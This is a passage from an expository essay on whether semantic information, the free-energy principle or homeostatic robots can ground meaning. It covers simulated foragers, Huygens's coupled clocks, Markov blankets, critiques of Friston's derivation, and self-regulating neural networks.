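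In this theory, energy measures both the resources information requires and its value, but requiring energy does not make information meaningful. The 0.95 meaningless bits have the same minimum energy requirement per bit as the rest. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) gives a similar example with three simple learning programs. At the theoretical minimum, a program that learns only the bit that determines which action keeps it viable dissipates 16 kT ln 2 in training. A program that memorises only one bit of noise dissipates the same amount and learns nothing useful. A program that memorises both bits dissipates 24 kT ln 2 and still has only one useful bit.

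### A forager with a faulty sensor

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to a more realistic simulation. A forager crosses a square field at constant speed, using fuel from a tank that starts half full, and dies when the tank is empty. It detects food up to 4 units away and collects any food within 1 unit. Each item adds a tenth of a tank. When the forager detects food, it turns towards the food and keeps going straight until it has collected something.

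The team scrambled the forager's information by making its sensor less accurate. At noise level η, the forager's heading is wrong by a random angle of up to η × 180 degrees in either direction. The sensor therefore narrows the direction of the food to a fraction η of a full circle, which is log₂(1/η) bits of information. For example, narrowing it to half a circle gives one bit, and narrowing it to an eighth of a circle gives three. The team measured viability as the forager's average lifetime. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels, which took about 8,000 hours of processor time.

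A little noise hardly shortened the forager's life, but beyond a threshold its average lifetime fell sharply. Sowinski and colleagues derived the threshold from geometry. Suppose the forager detects food at the edge of its sensor's range, R, and sets off at an angle θ to the correct direction. At its closest, it will pass the food at a distance of R sin θ, so it collects the food only if this is no more than its reach, r. The largest possible error is πη in radians, so the forager starts to miss food when

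sin(πη) = r/R

With r = 1 and R = 4, the critical angle is about 14.5 degrees. This corresponds to a noise level of about 0.08, or 3.6 bits. Greater accuracy only saves the forager small detours.

The threshold does not depend on the forager's speed or on how fast it uses fuel, and it was the same for four search strategies. This makes the result robust but weakens its connection with survival, because the geometry alone determines how accurate the sensor has to be. The need for fuel only makes a miss dangerous. A robot that collected coins with the same sensor and reach, and had nothing to lose, would start to miss coins at the same noise level.

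Any noise in the heading makes the forager's life slightly shorter, because it causes detours. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition requires viability to stay exactly the same, and a perfectly accurate heading contains infinitely many bits, so by that definition the forager would need them all. To get a finite answer, someone has to decide how much loss of viability is negligible.

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, made this decision explicit by allowing viability to fall by 10 percent. They criticised the earlier forager as too simple and instead simulated a bacterium that runs and tumbles like *E. coli*. It moves on a ten-by-ten grid and senses up to nine items of food in its own and neighbouring squares. It tumbles when the number of items falls or is zero, and otherwise keeps running. When food was scarce, a bacterium that could count only to three survived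 almost as well as one that could count to nine. When food was more plentiful, it had to count to four, because a lower limit made too many places look equally good.

A forager may not need information if food is plentiful enough. Sowinski and colleagues calculate that above a certain speed, which is lower in richer fields, their forager is effectively immortal even if its sensor is completely random. Scrambling the sensor would then do no harm, so the forager would have no semantic information. The same would apply to real bacteria in a vessel that a pump keeps supplied with broth, although their sugar receptors work just as they would in a pond. The receptors' states may well matter less to these cells, but it is much less plausible that the states were about sugar in the pond and are about nothing in the vessel.

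### Content as a probability distribution

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define the semantic content of a system's state, or what the state is about. It is the probability of each state of the environment, given the system's state, after the meaningless correlations have been scrambled. In the five-position example, a target of 1 means that the food is certainly in position 1. A target of 2 means that the food is equally likely to be in position 2, 3 or 4, although at the start the food was always in position 2 when the target was 2.

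This partly passes the test of aim, because it removes distinctions that make no difference to the agent. But it cannot separate things that always occur together. If a red leaf always lay beside the food, the target would be about the leaf as much as the food, because scrambling breaks the link between the agent and its environment but leaves the link between leaf and food intact.

The theory explains error less well. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that misrepresentation occurs when information has a negative viability value, and they demonstrate this with an agent that moves away from its target.

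| | Moves towards target | Moves away from target |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Semantic information | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Viability value | 22.1 bits | −13.7 bits |
| Thermodynamic multiplier | 9.5 | −5.9 |

The second agent would live longer with a random target, so its information harms it. The target correctly indicates where the food is, but the agent misuses that information, like someone who reads a map correctly and then walks the wrong way.

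A target of 1 when the food is in position 5 would be a real misrepresentation. But suppose a target of 1 is correct nine times out of ten. Its content is then that the food is probably in position 1 but may be elsewhere. That content isn't false on the tenth occasion, just as a forecast of a 90 percent chance of rain isn't false if the day turns out dry. The view that a state is about whatever triggers it had the same problem with slugs in the vending machine.

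Some animals flee from many harmless noises for every real predator, because fleeing takes little time or energy and being caught is fatal. If we instead took a state to be about its most probable cause and treated its other causes as errors, the state that makes these animals flee would be about harmless noises.

### Choosing the boundary, the timescale and the starting point

The test of ownership requires content to belong to the system, not to an observer. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the division between system and environment, the timescale and the starting distribution generally reflect the researcher's interests. These choices can change the answer completely. The same memory of hidden food has a high viability value for the bird over a year but practically none over an hour, because no healthy bird starves in an hour. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via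 Semantic Information Theory* (2025), an engineering application, also notes that the result depends strictly on the chosen moment.

The researcher also chooses the measure of viability. Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as defined from within the system, and Bartlett and colleagues say it is not imposed from outside. In the original paper, however, Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist determines it. They defend viability as less arbitrary than most goals, because nearly every goal requires a system to continue existing. But the mathematics also allows other goals. Stano (2023), in *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life*, describes a model of an artificial cell that makes a toxin when it detects a signal from cancer cells. The cell shares 2.32 bits of information with its environment, of which 1.92 are semantic, but "viability" here means success in making the toxin.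 Stano acknowledges that the designer set this goal and gave the cell its knowledge.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a researcher could choose more objectively by searching for the boundaries, timescales and starting distributions that give the most semantic information, or the highest viability value, and so discover which parts of the world are agents. They leave open which of these quantities to maximise. A deeper problem is that maximising viability value identifies the world in which the agent's knowledge would be most useful, which need not be the world it lives in. Suppose we apply the proposal to their five-position agent and vary only where the food starts. Viability value is highest when the food is always at one end or the other, because half of the agents with random targets would then starve. The agent would have one bit of semantic information instead of 1.37.

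*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) studies the boundaries of patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Its method traces a pattern's descendants without fixing their shape in advance, but a short program must be able to find each descendant from what is known about the original. This requirement rules out boundaries drawn cell by cell around wherever the information happens to be. It makes the boundary less arbitrary, but a pattern can have an objective boundary without being about anything.

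Djordjevic, who uses semantic information to define intelligence, concedes that physics alone does not supply the standard of viability, and says that for an artificial system the standard can be a goal that people have specified. Content that depends on such a goal is derived, like the vending machine's.

### Starving without using energy

Kolchinsky and Wolpert remark in a footnote that much of their approach applies to any dynamical system, not only physical ones. The simulated foragers are an example of a non-physical system. A forager's fuel is a number in a computer's memory, and the program ends the run when that number reaches zero. The computer uses real energy, but not to keep the forager in existence. Simulating a forager that starves early takes less computing, and therefore less electricity, than simulating one that lives for a long time.

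The calculation would be the same if the numbers described a real animal. If semantic information is sufficient for meaning, the simulated forager's sensor readings mean something to it, even though it has no metabolism and spends no energy on maintaining itself. Someone who finds this unacceptable can require the threat to existence to be real. That may be sensible, but it adds to the theory and needs its own defence. The original paper's link to thermodynamics doesn't provide that defence. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose negative entropy partly to connect viability with heat and work, but Sowinski and colleagues replaced it with average lifetime, and Brand and colleagues with the proportion of bacteria still alive, neither of which requires any physics.

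Stano gives a different reason for preferring real chemistry, which is that a simulation's designer determines every possible interaction in advance, whereas real molecules can interact in ways nobody planned. A chemical system could therefore become sensitive to something new, though Stano regards what simulations can produce as unresolved. The argument depends on how open a system is to its surroundings, not on how much energy it uses.

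*Exo-Daisy World* (2024), by Sowinski and two collaborators from the forager study, applies the theory to a simulated planet whose living things help regulate its climate, and reports a similar threshold. Stano noted in 2023 that experiments were still missing. In 2025 Bartlett and colleagues proposed one, in which simple self-copying molecules would grow in a flow reactor under changing light. Such an experiment could show that information helps a real chemical system persist, but not whether that information can be true or false.

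### Knowledge that makes no difference to survival

The mistaken belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia suggested that coupling was too strong a requirement for content, and it suggests the same about a contribution to survival. Most people who hold this belief will live just as long as if they knew the capital was Canberra, so their belief contains no semantic information on Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition. A contribution to survival is therefore too strong a requirement for content, even before we consider thoughts about numbers.

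A defender could point out that memory as a whole helps people survive, even if this particular memory does not, and that scrambling everything a person knows would probably be fatal. But this explains why people have memories, not why one of them is about Australia. The method assigns meaning by separating the bits that matter for survival from those that don't, and the belief about Sydney is among those that don't.

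*Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett, 2024) makes a related objection. If the Buddha's early inspirations had been scrambled, he might have remained an ordinary prince and lived just as long, but the next 2,500 years would have been very different. Bartlett therefore drops viability and counts any effect on the future. The method compares the probabilities of a system's possible futures with and without the scrambling, and divides the difference by the number of bits scrambled.

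Bartlett's measure gives the Buddha's teachings a great deal of meaning, as it should. But it no longer depends on whether the effect is good or bad for anyone, or on whether the information belongs to anything that could use it. It would also give a great deal of meaning to the positions of a few pebbles on a mountainside, because they can determine whether a landslide blocks the valley below.

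## Two clocks on one beam: meaning from the free-energy principle

In 1665 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam soon fell into step, their pendulums swinging in opposite directions. Each pendulum moves the beam slightly, and the beam moves the other pendulum. Once the clocks are in step, someone who sees one pendulum at the left end of its swing knows the other is at the right end. The state of each clock therefore carries information about the other.

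The free-energy principle seems to imply that one clock has something close to beliefs about the other, though few people would say that it has beliefs. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to all living things. According to the principle, we can describe any system that persists as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses. Kolchinsky and Wolpert left researchers to choose a system's boundary and the measure of its viability, whereas Friston hopes to derive both from the system's own statistics. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr, Friston and colleagues (2018) use the clocks to ask what a system needs beyond this kind of coupling.

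### The Markov blanket

A grandmother's genes tell us something about her granddaughter's. But if we already know the genes of both the girl's parents, the grandmother's genes tell us nothing more. The parents' genes screen off the grandmother's. A Markov blanket does the same for a system's inside and outside: once we know the state of the blanket, each is statistically independent of the other. In symbols,

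p(η, μ | s, a) = p(η | s, a) p(μ | s, a)

where η stands for the external states, μ for the internal states, and s and a for the sensory and active states that make up the blanket. Friston's original version also specifies which states may directly affect which. A simplified bacterium illustrates the division.

| States | In the bacterium | What may directly affect them |
|---|---|---|
| External (η) | Sugar in the water | Sensory and active states |
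| Sensory (s) | Sugar bound to receptors | External and active states |
| Internal (μ) | Signalling proteins | Sensory and active states |
| Active (a) | Turning of the flagella | Sensory and internal states |

Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as the clocks' Markov blanket because the clocks would stop affecting each other if it could not move. That shows that all influence between the clocks passes through the beam, but a Markov blanket must meet the stricter condition of screening off, which means that once the beam's state is known, one clock's state adds no information about the other's. Huygens's clocks do not seem to meet this condition. When the pendulums swing in opposite directions, their pushes on the beam cancel and it hardly moves. Each pendulum's position can then be inferred from the other's but not from the beam.

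The beam is a common effect of both pendulums, which statisticians call a collider. Learning about a common effect tends to make its causes statistically dependent. If we know that two friends spent 50 pounds on dinner, learning what one spent tells us what the other did. Similarly, the clocks would remain dependent even given a complete record of the beam's motion, since anyone who knew the total push and one pendulum's share could work out the other's.

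We could repair the example by hanging each clock from its own beam and joining the beams with a spring. Only one pendulum would then act directly on each beam, and the complete record of both beams would screen the clocks off from each other, as long as random disturbances to the different parts were independent. But it seems implausible that adding a beam and a spring would give the clocks beliefs.

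### Variational free energy

Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of a spider that detects flies only through vibrations in its web. Suppose that the web is shaking, and that something inside the spider encodes a probability that it has caught a fly. The variational free energy is

F = −ln p(b) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)]

- **b** is the state of the blanket, here the shaking.
- **p** is the generative model, which gives the probability of each combination of external state and blanket state.
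- **−ln p(b)** is the surprisal, which is larger the less probable the blanket state is.
- **q(η)** is the probability distribution over external states that the internal states encode.
- **p(η | b)** is the posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the external states once b is known.
- **D** is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from the posterior. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

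Suppose a fly is in the web 20 percent of the time. A fly makes the web shake 90 percent of the time, and wind shakes an empty web 15 percent of the time. So the web shakes 30 percent of the time (0.18 + 0.12), and the surprisal of a shake is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20 nats. The posterior probability of a fly is 0.18/0.30, or 60 percent. If the spider's internal state still encodes 20 percent, the divergence is about 0.33 and the free energy about 1.54. If the state changes to encode 60 percent, the divergence falls to zero and the free energy to 1.20.

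Friston and his colleagues call this kind of internal change "perception". The spider can also act, which changes the blanket state and so the surprisal. Active inference means reducing free energy through both perception and action. With these numbers a still web is less surprising than a shaking one, so the spider might seem to do best where nothing ever touches its web. Supporters reply that the model covers the animal's whole way of life. A spider that never catches anything soon enters states in which living spiders are rarely found.

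None of this requires the spider to calculate anything. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the principle to product design, states it as a conditional. If a system has a Markov blanket and we can describe it as though it had a generative model that it keeps updating, then we can rewrite the equations for its behaviour as movement downhill on free energy, apart from a circulating component. The description in terms of a model is an assumption here, so it can hardly also be evidence that the system has beliefs.

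### Why it is not the free energy of physics

In thermodynamics, the free energy of a system at constant temperature is U − TS, where U is its internal energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. It limits the work the system can do and is measured in joules. Variational free energy, F, can also be written in a similar form, as the average of −ln p(η, b) under q minus the entropy of q. *A Variational Synthesis of Evolutionary and Developmental Dynamics* explains that the name comes from this "energy minus entropy" form. But the "energy" here is a measure of improbability, F is not measured in joules, and its formula contains no temperature.

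Thermodynamic and variational free energy can behave differently. A clock driven by a falling weight loses usable energy with every tick until the weight reaches the floor. Its variational free energy depends on which model we use and what we take its states to encode, and may stay roughly constant all week. An organism stays alive by keeping its thermodynamic free energy well above the minimum, which its body approaches as it decays after death. According to the free-energy principle, the same organism keeps its variational free energy low, so confusing the two quantities would lead to the false conclusion that organisms work towards their own decay.

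The principle therefore does not ground meaning in energy use. When the spider's internal state moves from 20 to 60 percent, F falls by 0.33 nats, however many joules the change takes. Thermodynamics enters through a different assumption, that the system is in a nonequilibrium steady state, where energy keeps flowing through it while the probability of finding it in each state stays the same. This energy flow helps explain how the system persists, but not what its states are about.

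### A formal theory of semantics

*Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) argues that the principle can explain what internal states are about. For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states, and we can pair them so that the average internal state identifies the distribution. A change inside the system can then be described both as a physical change and as a change in what the system "believes" about the outside.

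They make this precise with two ways of measuring distance, which they call information geometries. The intrinsic geometry measures distances between probability distributions over internal states. The extrinsic geometry measures distances between the distributions over external states that the internal states encode. Suppose a nerve in the spider fires 50 times a second when the encoded probability of a fly is 50%, 51 times when it is 51%, and so on. If the firing rate is equally variable at every level, a rise from 50 to 51 is as large as a rise from 98 to 99 in the intrinsic geometry. In the extrinsic geometry, the second rise is much larger, because the divergence of the new encoded distribution from the old is about 16 times as large.

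The resulting content is modest. Ramstead and colleagues stress that these "beliefs" are probability distributions, which are not true or false in the way sentences are. The external states in the model need not correspond to anything real, and all of an organism's internal states carry content, not only those of its nerves. They say such a system acts as if it were directed at features of its surroundings. They answer the objection that correlation alone is not content by saying that the semantics is already built into the system's dynamics.

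That reply doesn't seem enough, because the pairing works in both directions. For each blanket state there is also an average external state and a distribution over internal states. If the bacterium's proteins have beliefs about the sugar in a pond, the sugar also has beliefs about the proteins. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept the equivalent for the clocks, describing each as a model of the other. The pairing is also easy to obtain. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) show in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* that in linear systems it can exist even without a Markov blanket.

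Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that misrepresentation remains an open problem. They suggest free energy might help, since a high value indicates that the current hypothesis explains the sensory data poorly. But free energy does not track falsehood. When wind shakes the web and the spider's state encodes a 60 percent chance of a fly, F is 1.20, the same as if a fly were there. The divergence compares the state with the best guess available from the blanket, not with what is outside. If a small bird hits the web, which almost never happens, the surprisal is very high even if the spider's state encodes "bird" with complete accuracy.

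### Gaps in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai examined Friston's 2013 derivation of the principle in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020). They found that different papers define the Markov blanket in two ways, by which variables directly affect which or by statistical independence, and that neither definition implies the other. In one of their examples, four variables affect one another only in the ways the first definition allows, but the internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the sensory and active variables are held fixed, because influences circulate through the system over time.

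Friston also claimed that we can always find a distribution q, depending only on the internal state, that lets us write the system's behaviour as movement downhill on F. Biehl and colleagues give counterexamples. They also reject his next step, which was to argue that because the divergence has no slope, it must be at its minimum, so q must equal the posterior. If the divergence has no slope anywhere, it is constant, but it can be constant at any value. In one of their examples it can be as large as we like, so the internal states could encode a very inaccurate distribution and still obey the equations.

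Later versions of the principle avoid these counterexamples by tying the belief to the most likely internal state, given the blanket, instead of the actual one. But the blanket alone determines the most likely state, so Biehl and colleagues question whether the belief belongs to the inside of the system. In the clocks, the belief would depend on the beams and not on what the pendulum was doing, which is a serious problem for the test of ownership. Their criticisms do not affect models in which researchers assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy, and they leave open whether the general argument can be repaired.

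Aguilera and colleagues asked how many systems satisfy the principle's assumptions. They studied the simplest suitable cases, linear systems with random noise and weak connections. In such a system with one variable of each kind, the dependence that remains between inside and outside once the blanket is fixed is roughly proportional to

(effect of s on η × effect of s on μ) + (effect of a on η × effect of a on μ)

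This is zero in a one-way loop, in which the outside affects the senses, the senses affect the inside, the inside affects action and action affects the outside. In most other systems it is zero only if the two products happen to cancel.

The derivation also requires no solenoidal coupling between the four kinds of state. Solenoidal flow is circulation that leaves the overall probabilities unchanged, as stirred coffee moves without changing its level in the cup. The one-way loop fails this requirement. Aguilera and colleagues found that weakly connected systems satisfy it only if neighbouring parts affect each other symmetrically, and Biehl and colleagues reached a related result. In a system that meets both requirements, the sensory states do not directly affect the inside and the active states do not directly affect the outside, so calling them sensory and active is odd. Real organisms are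 also far from symmetrical. For example, the sugar in a pond strongly affects a bacterium's receptors, which hardly affect the sugar.

Another problem is that the equations give the average direction of change over all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state, but what a system does next also depends on its own past. In simulations by Aguilera and colleagues, the average and the actual behaviour diverged even with very little noise. In one two-variable example, the average direction pointed away from a resting point while the system was spiralling into it.

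Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr, whom Aguilera and colleagues quote, accept that the inference appears only on average, and compare it to averaging a brain's responses to many repetitions of a stimulus. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel reply that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprisal and free energy, especially their slopes and minima. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel concedes that two of the critical derivations are largely correct. He conjectures that the principle will recover its explanatory power if it describes whole histories, or paths, instead of momentary states. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) defines the blanket in terms of paths.

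A definition based on paths could account for a system's past and would avoid some of the counterexamples. But the two clocks on separate beams satisfy that definition. The technical critics object that the principle applies to too few systems. Broadening it to answer them would make it harder to treat as a theory of meaning, because more things without minds would meet its conditions.

### Looking for a blanket in a chemical pattern

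Markov blankets came from the study of statistical models, where they show which variables a researcher can ignore when predicting a given one. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, summarises two objections to treating them as boundaries in nature. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Friston's followers confuse this statistical tool with a real boundary through which influences must pass. Vicente Raja and colleagues call the procedure a trick, because a researcher who draws a blanket around a system after the fact can redescribe almost any behaviour as inference. Ramstead and colleagues themselves write that we use blankets to individuate systems "stipulatively". *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference* goes further and classes active inference itself as a scientists' tool, unlike synchronised pendulums,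 which it classes as a natural phenomenon.

Pearson looked for Markov blankets in a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse. The simulation produces spots that grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die. If simple persisting things have Markov blankets, these spots should be good candidates. Pearson compared the average concentration inside each spot with that in a ring just outside, and measured how much information each gave about the other.

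| What Pearson held fixed | Dependence between inside and outside |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 nats |
| Flow of both chemicals across the boundary | 0.130 nats |
| Concentrations of both chemicals at the boundary | 0.061 nats |

A true blanket would reduce the dependence to zero, but fixing the flow increased it by 73 percent. The flow is a collider, like the beam, because it depends on the concentrations on both sides. A wider band of the surrounding chemicals, about as thick as the spot's radius, screened the inside from everything beyond the band. But when Pearson drew circles of the same size where there was no spot, a thinner band was enough. This screening comes from diffusion and does not distinguish a spot from an empty patch.

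The experiment has limits. Pearson used averages for the inside and outside, tested single moments instead of histories, and simulated a system without noise, while Friston's theory assumes noise. A defender could still look for a blanket of another kind.

Pearson's other conclusion, which does not depend on finding one, is that a well-behaved variational free energy is no evidence of inference. He defined a variational free energy for the spots, and it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as a supporter might hope. But it closely followed a much simpler quantity, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, with a correlation of 0.93, and the simulation's equations contain nothing that could represent a belief. He could not calculate the thermodynamic counterpart because the model's main reaction runs in only one direction, which makes its entropy production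 undefined.

### Expected states and self-production

Kirchhoff and colleagues connect the free-energy principle with enactivism by claiming that any system with a Markov blanket continually generates itself. Their own example of the clocks contradicts this, because a clock can swing in step with another for years without making any of its own parts.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer reject the attempt to derive self-production from a steady state. Autopoiesis (self-production) concerns which processes produce which others, while a steady state concerns only how often a system is in each of its possible conditions. The clocks have something close to a steady state but don't produce themselves. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly produces itself throughout without a steady state, since it never returns to its earlier form. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer mention metamorphosis,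 the growth of embryos and symbiosis as changes that a theory of steady states cannot easily describe.

What is expected of an organism can also differ from what is good for it. If an animal has been ill for most of its life, illness is its most probable condition and recovery would be surprising. The same is true of every member of a species with a common parasite. A supporter of the free-energy principle can build health into the generative model, but then needs a reason to prefer health that doesn't depend on how often it occurs.

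Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, reply that the principle might still describe systems with a history. Some systems repeatedly approach stable patterns without ever settling into one, and so can keep changing as they learn. They add that the principle is general enough to describe many different systems, at least approximately. But they acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models their reply requires. They also accept that enactivism must supply the account of meaning, and would use the principle to model it, for instance in robots with self-sustaining habits of movement.

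*A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise treats the organisation of the living system as prior to its probabilistic description, and denies that having a Markov blanket makes a system alive or an agent. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) is more sympathetic to the principle, but it too says that self-production and self-organisation generate an organism's boundary. On this view, the blanket describes that boundary and is a consequence of whatever makes the system an agent.

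### Clocks that could choose their beam

Kirchhoff and colleagues agree that the clocks lack something. They say the clocks perform mere active inference, because each responds to its present situation and cannot change its relation to its surroundings. Organisms perform adaptive active inference. They have a generative model of the future and choose the action with the lowest expected free energy, which depends on how surprising the action's results are likely to be and how much uncertainty the action would remove. An animal that can't swim stays away from a riverbank because of what would happen if it fell in. Kirchhoff and colleagues also imagine pendulums that could jump from beam to beam, searching for small movements that would reveal another pendulum.

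This difference is real, but it is one of organisation. A chess program compares the likely results of possible moves, and a route planner chooses between roads by their predicted delays, yet neither has to maintain a body. We might exclude them because people set their goals, but the criterion would then be the origin of the goals, not the ability to look ahead. In the riverbank example, Kirchhoff and colleagues attribute the animal's expectation that creatures like it are not found in water partly to natural selection, after others of its kind drowned. That makes their account of the goal similar to teleosemantics.

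Whether a bacterium qualifies depends on how literally we read the condition. Kiverstein and colleagues describe a simulated bacterium, by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues, that learned to find food by minimising expected free energy. But real *E. coli* compares the present with the last few seconds, and nothing in its known signalling pathway compares the likely results of running and tumbling. If adaptive active inference requires a mechanism for comparing those results, *E. coli* doesn't have it. If the bacterium only has to behave as if it had one, the same kind of description also fits the clocks, and Kiverstein and colleagues themselves say that calling the clocks' behaviour inference is "only a description".

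The clocks do not have beliefs about each other in any sense that would solve the symbol-grounding problem. If someone holds one pendulum still, the other keeps swinging for a while. This is a mistake only if we call it one, because nothing about the clock makes agreement with its neighbour correct. Its swing is also no more about the other pendulum than about the beam. A Markov blanket and a steady state are therefore not enough for content. Requiring a choice between possible futures as well does exclude the clocks, but that requirement adds a kind of computation, not irreversibility or metabolism.

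The philosopher Wanja Wiese has proposed adding a more physical condition, to separate systems that have consciousness from computers that only simulate it. In a brain, the parts that carry out the inference affect one another directly. In a conventional computer, the numbers that stand for those parts sit in memory, and a separate processor reads and changes them, so the machine's pattern of cause and effect differs from that of the system it simulates. Wiese's condition would therefore exclude an organism or a pair of clocks simulated on an ordinary computer. But a machine with a different design might meet it without having a metabolism, and two real clocks would meet it because they push on each other through the beam.

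## Robots that must keep themselves running

For the simulated foragers, starving meant only that a number in a computer's memory reached zero, and falling out of step would not have damaged the two clocks. A robot is a physical object that can break, overheat or run out of power far from a socket. If meaning depends on stakes, engineers might be able to supply them by building a robot that has to act well to keep running. It is hard to make those stakes the robot's own, because its builders usually also decide what counts as acting well.

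### The homeostat and the swapped sensors

Homeostasis is an organism's regulation of its internal conditions, such as body temperature, within the range that keeps it alive. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine to imitate this process. Each of its four identical units had a pivoted magnet whose position controlled the current the unit sent to the others. When a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch changed how that unit responded to its inputs and kept stepping through 25 settings with random values until the magnet stayed within its limits. The machine found a stable combination by trial and error from the 390,625 possible across the four units. If Ashby reversed a connection, the magnets could swing out of bounds and the search would begin again.

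Ezequiel Di Paolo applied the same principle to a simulated robot in 2000. The robot had a light sensor on each side, two motors and a small neural network. The connections between its neurons changed only when the neurons' activity left set bounds. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to select networks that steered the robot toward lights and kept their neurons' activity within those bounds. He then swapped the left and right sensors, so that a light on the left registered as a light on the right. At first the robot turned away from lights. This pushed its neurons' activity out of bounds, its connections began to change, and in time it approached lights again, although the sensors had never been swapped during evolution. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* traces the design to an experiment that Taylor reported in 1962, in which a person adapted to spectacles that distorted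 the visual field.

The recovery is impressive because nothing in the robot measured whether it was reaching lights. It regained its old behaviour by regaining its internal stability. But stability accompanied light-seeking only because Di Paolo had selected for both. If he had rewarded robots for seeking the dark, the same rule would presumably have restored dark-seeking. Staying within the bounds also didn't protect the robot from anything, since a neuron outside them did not wear out and a robot that never recovered would have kept driving away from lights indefinitely.

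### Why sensors and motors are not enough

Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that such robots need more than a body with sensors and motors for meaning. They accept that such a body is necessary, because an agent whose actions change what it senses does not have to rely on an internal description of the world that soon goes out of date. But the actions of a thermostat also change what it senses, as do those of a torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship, and the goals of both belong to the people who made them.

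Froese and Ziemke argue that adding a motivation to the program does not help. Domenico Parisi gave a robot two extra numerical inputs, which he called "hunger" and "thirst". These inputs affected the robot's behavior, but Froese and Ziemke argue that they only made the path from sensors to motors more complicated.

Froese and Ziemke make a similar objection to a definition of cognition by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, who count a system as cognitive if it uses its sensations to trigger actions that satisfy a "viability constraint". One of Bourgine and Stewart's examples is a robot that moves around a table without stopping or falling off. Froese and Ziemke add an arbitrary constraint, that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. The robot would then count as cognitive until it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot.

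Their own account follows Hans Jonas, who wrote that a machine exists whether it is running or at rest, while for an organism "to be going is its very existence". They derive two design principles from this. An artificial agent must generate and sustain its own identity under precarious conditions, and it must adapt, acting to stay within its limits as Di Paolo requires of organisms. They call the first requirement the "hard problem" of enactive AI and warn engineers against tackling the second alone, because an agent needs a self for whose sake it adapts.

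The table example is a good argument against letting an observer choose the standard of success, but it does not show that a machine must make itself to have a standard of its own. Froese and Ziemke concede in a note that their claim about metabolism and meaning does not follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it supports. They also leave open whether something other than metabolism could meet the first requirement. This matters in practice because they think it may be impossible to build a robot that fully metabolises.

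### A network that regulates its own learning

In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed a less demanding way to give a machine something to lose. They suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could detect damage to their own bodies. They thought a robot that regulated its condition to stay intact might have something like feelings that it could use to evaluate its behaviour.

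Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested part of this idea in software. They complain that in earlier work, including Di Paolo's, designers told a system to keep some arbitrary value within a range and labelled the value "homeostatic", while the system's own operation was never at risk. Their network classifies images of handwritten digits, and the digits affect its learning rate, which determines how much its connections change after each example. If the rate is too low, the network adapts slowly. If it is too high, new examples wipe out what it learned from old ones. The rate starts at 0.005, and about once every 100 images the network goes through these steps:

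1. It assigns a digit to the current image.
2. If the assigned digit is 5 or more, it predicts that "ingesting" the image would raise its learning rate by 0.0005. If the digit is 4 or less, it predicts a fall of the same size.
3. It trains a simulated copy of itself on its most recent images, up to 100 of them, at the changed rate, and does the same at its present rate.
4. It ingests the image if the changed rate makes the copy more accurate, and otherwise rejects it.

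Man and colleagues made the world unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits. After a swap of 0 and 9, for example, the correct label for a picture of a 0 was "nine", and a digit that had lowered the learning rate now raised it. They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate drifted randomly, and they ran each network 20 times.

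With no swaps, the constant network was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly less accurate, and this gap stayed small up to about 10 swaps per pass through the training images. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The network that changed its learning rate at random did badly, and its results varied greatly between runs. Results were similar for pictures of clothing. When calm and stormy periods alternated, the homeostatic network quickly raised its learning rate in a storm but hardly lowered it afterwards, which may have made it less accurate in later calm periods.

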